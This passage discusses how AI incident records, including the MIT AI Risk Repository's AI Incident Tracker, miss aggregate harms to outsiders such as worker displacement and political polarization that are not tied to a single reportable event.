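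Incident records also miss much of the harm to outsiders. The guide normally excludes trends and aggregate claims that editors can't connect to a specific event. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database, but according to its description, this doesn't capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Political polarization builds up in the same way, so a voter affected by it may have no event to report, even though a lawsuit over one teenager's lost sleep can become an incident.
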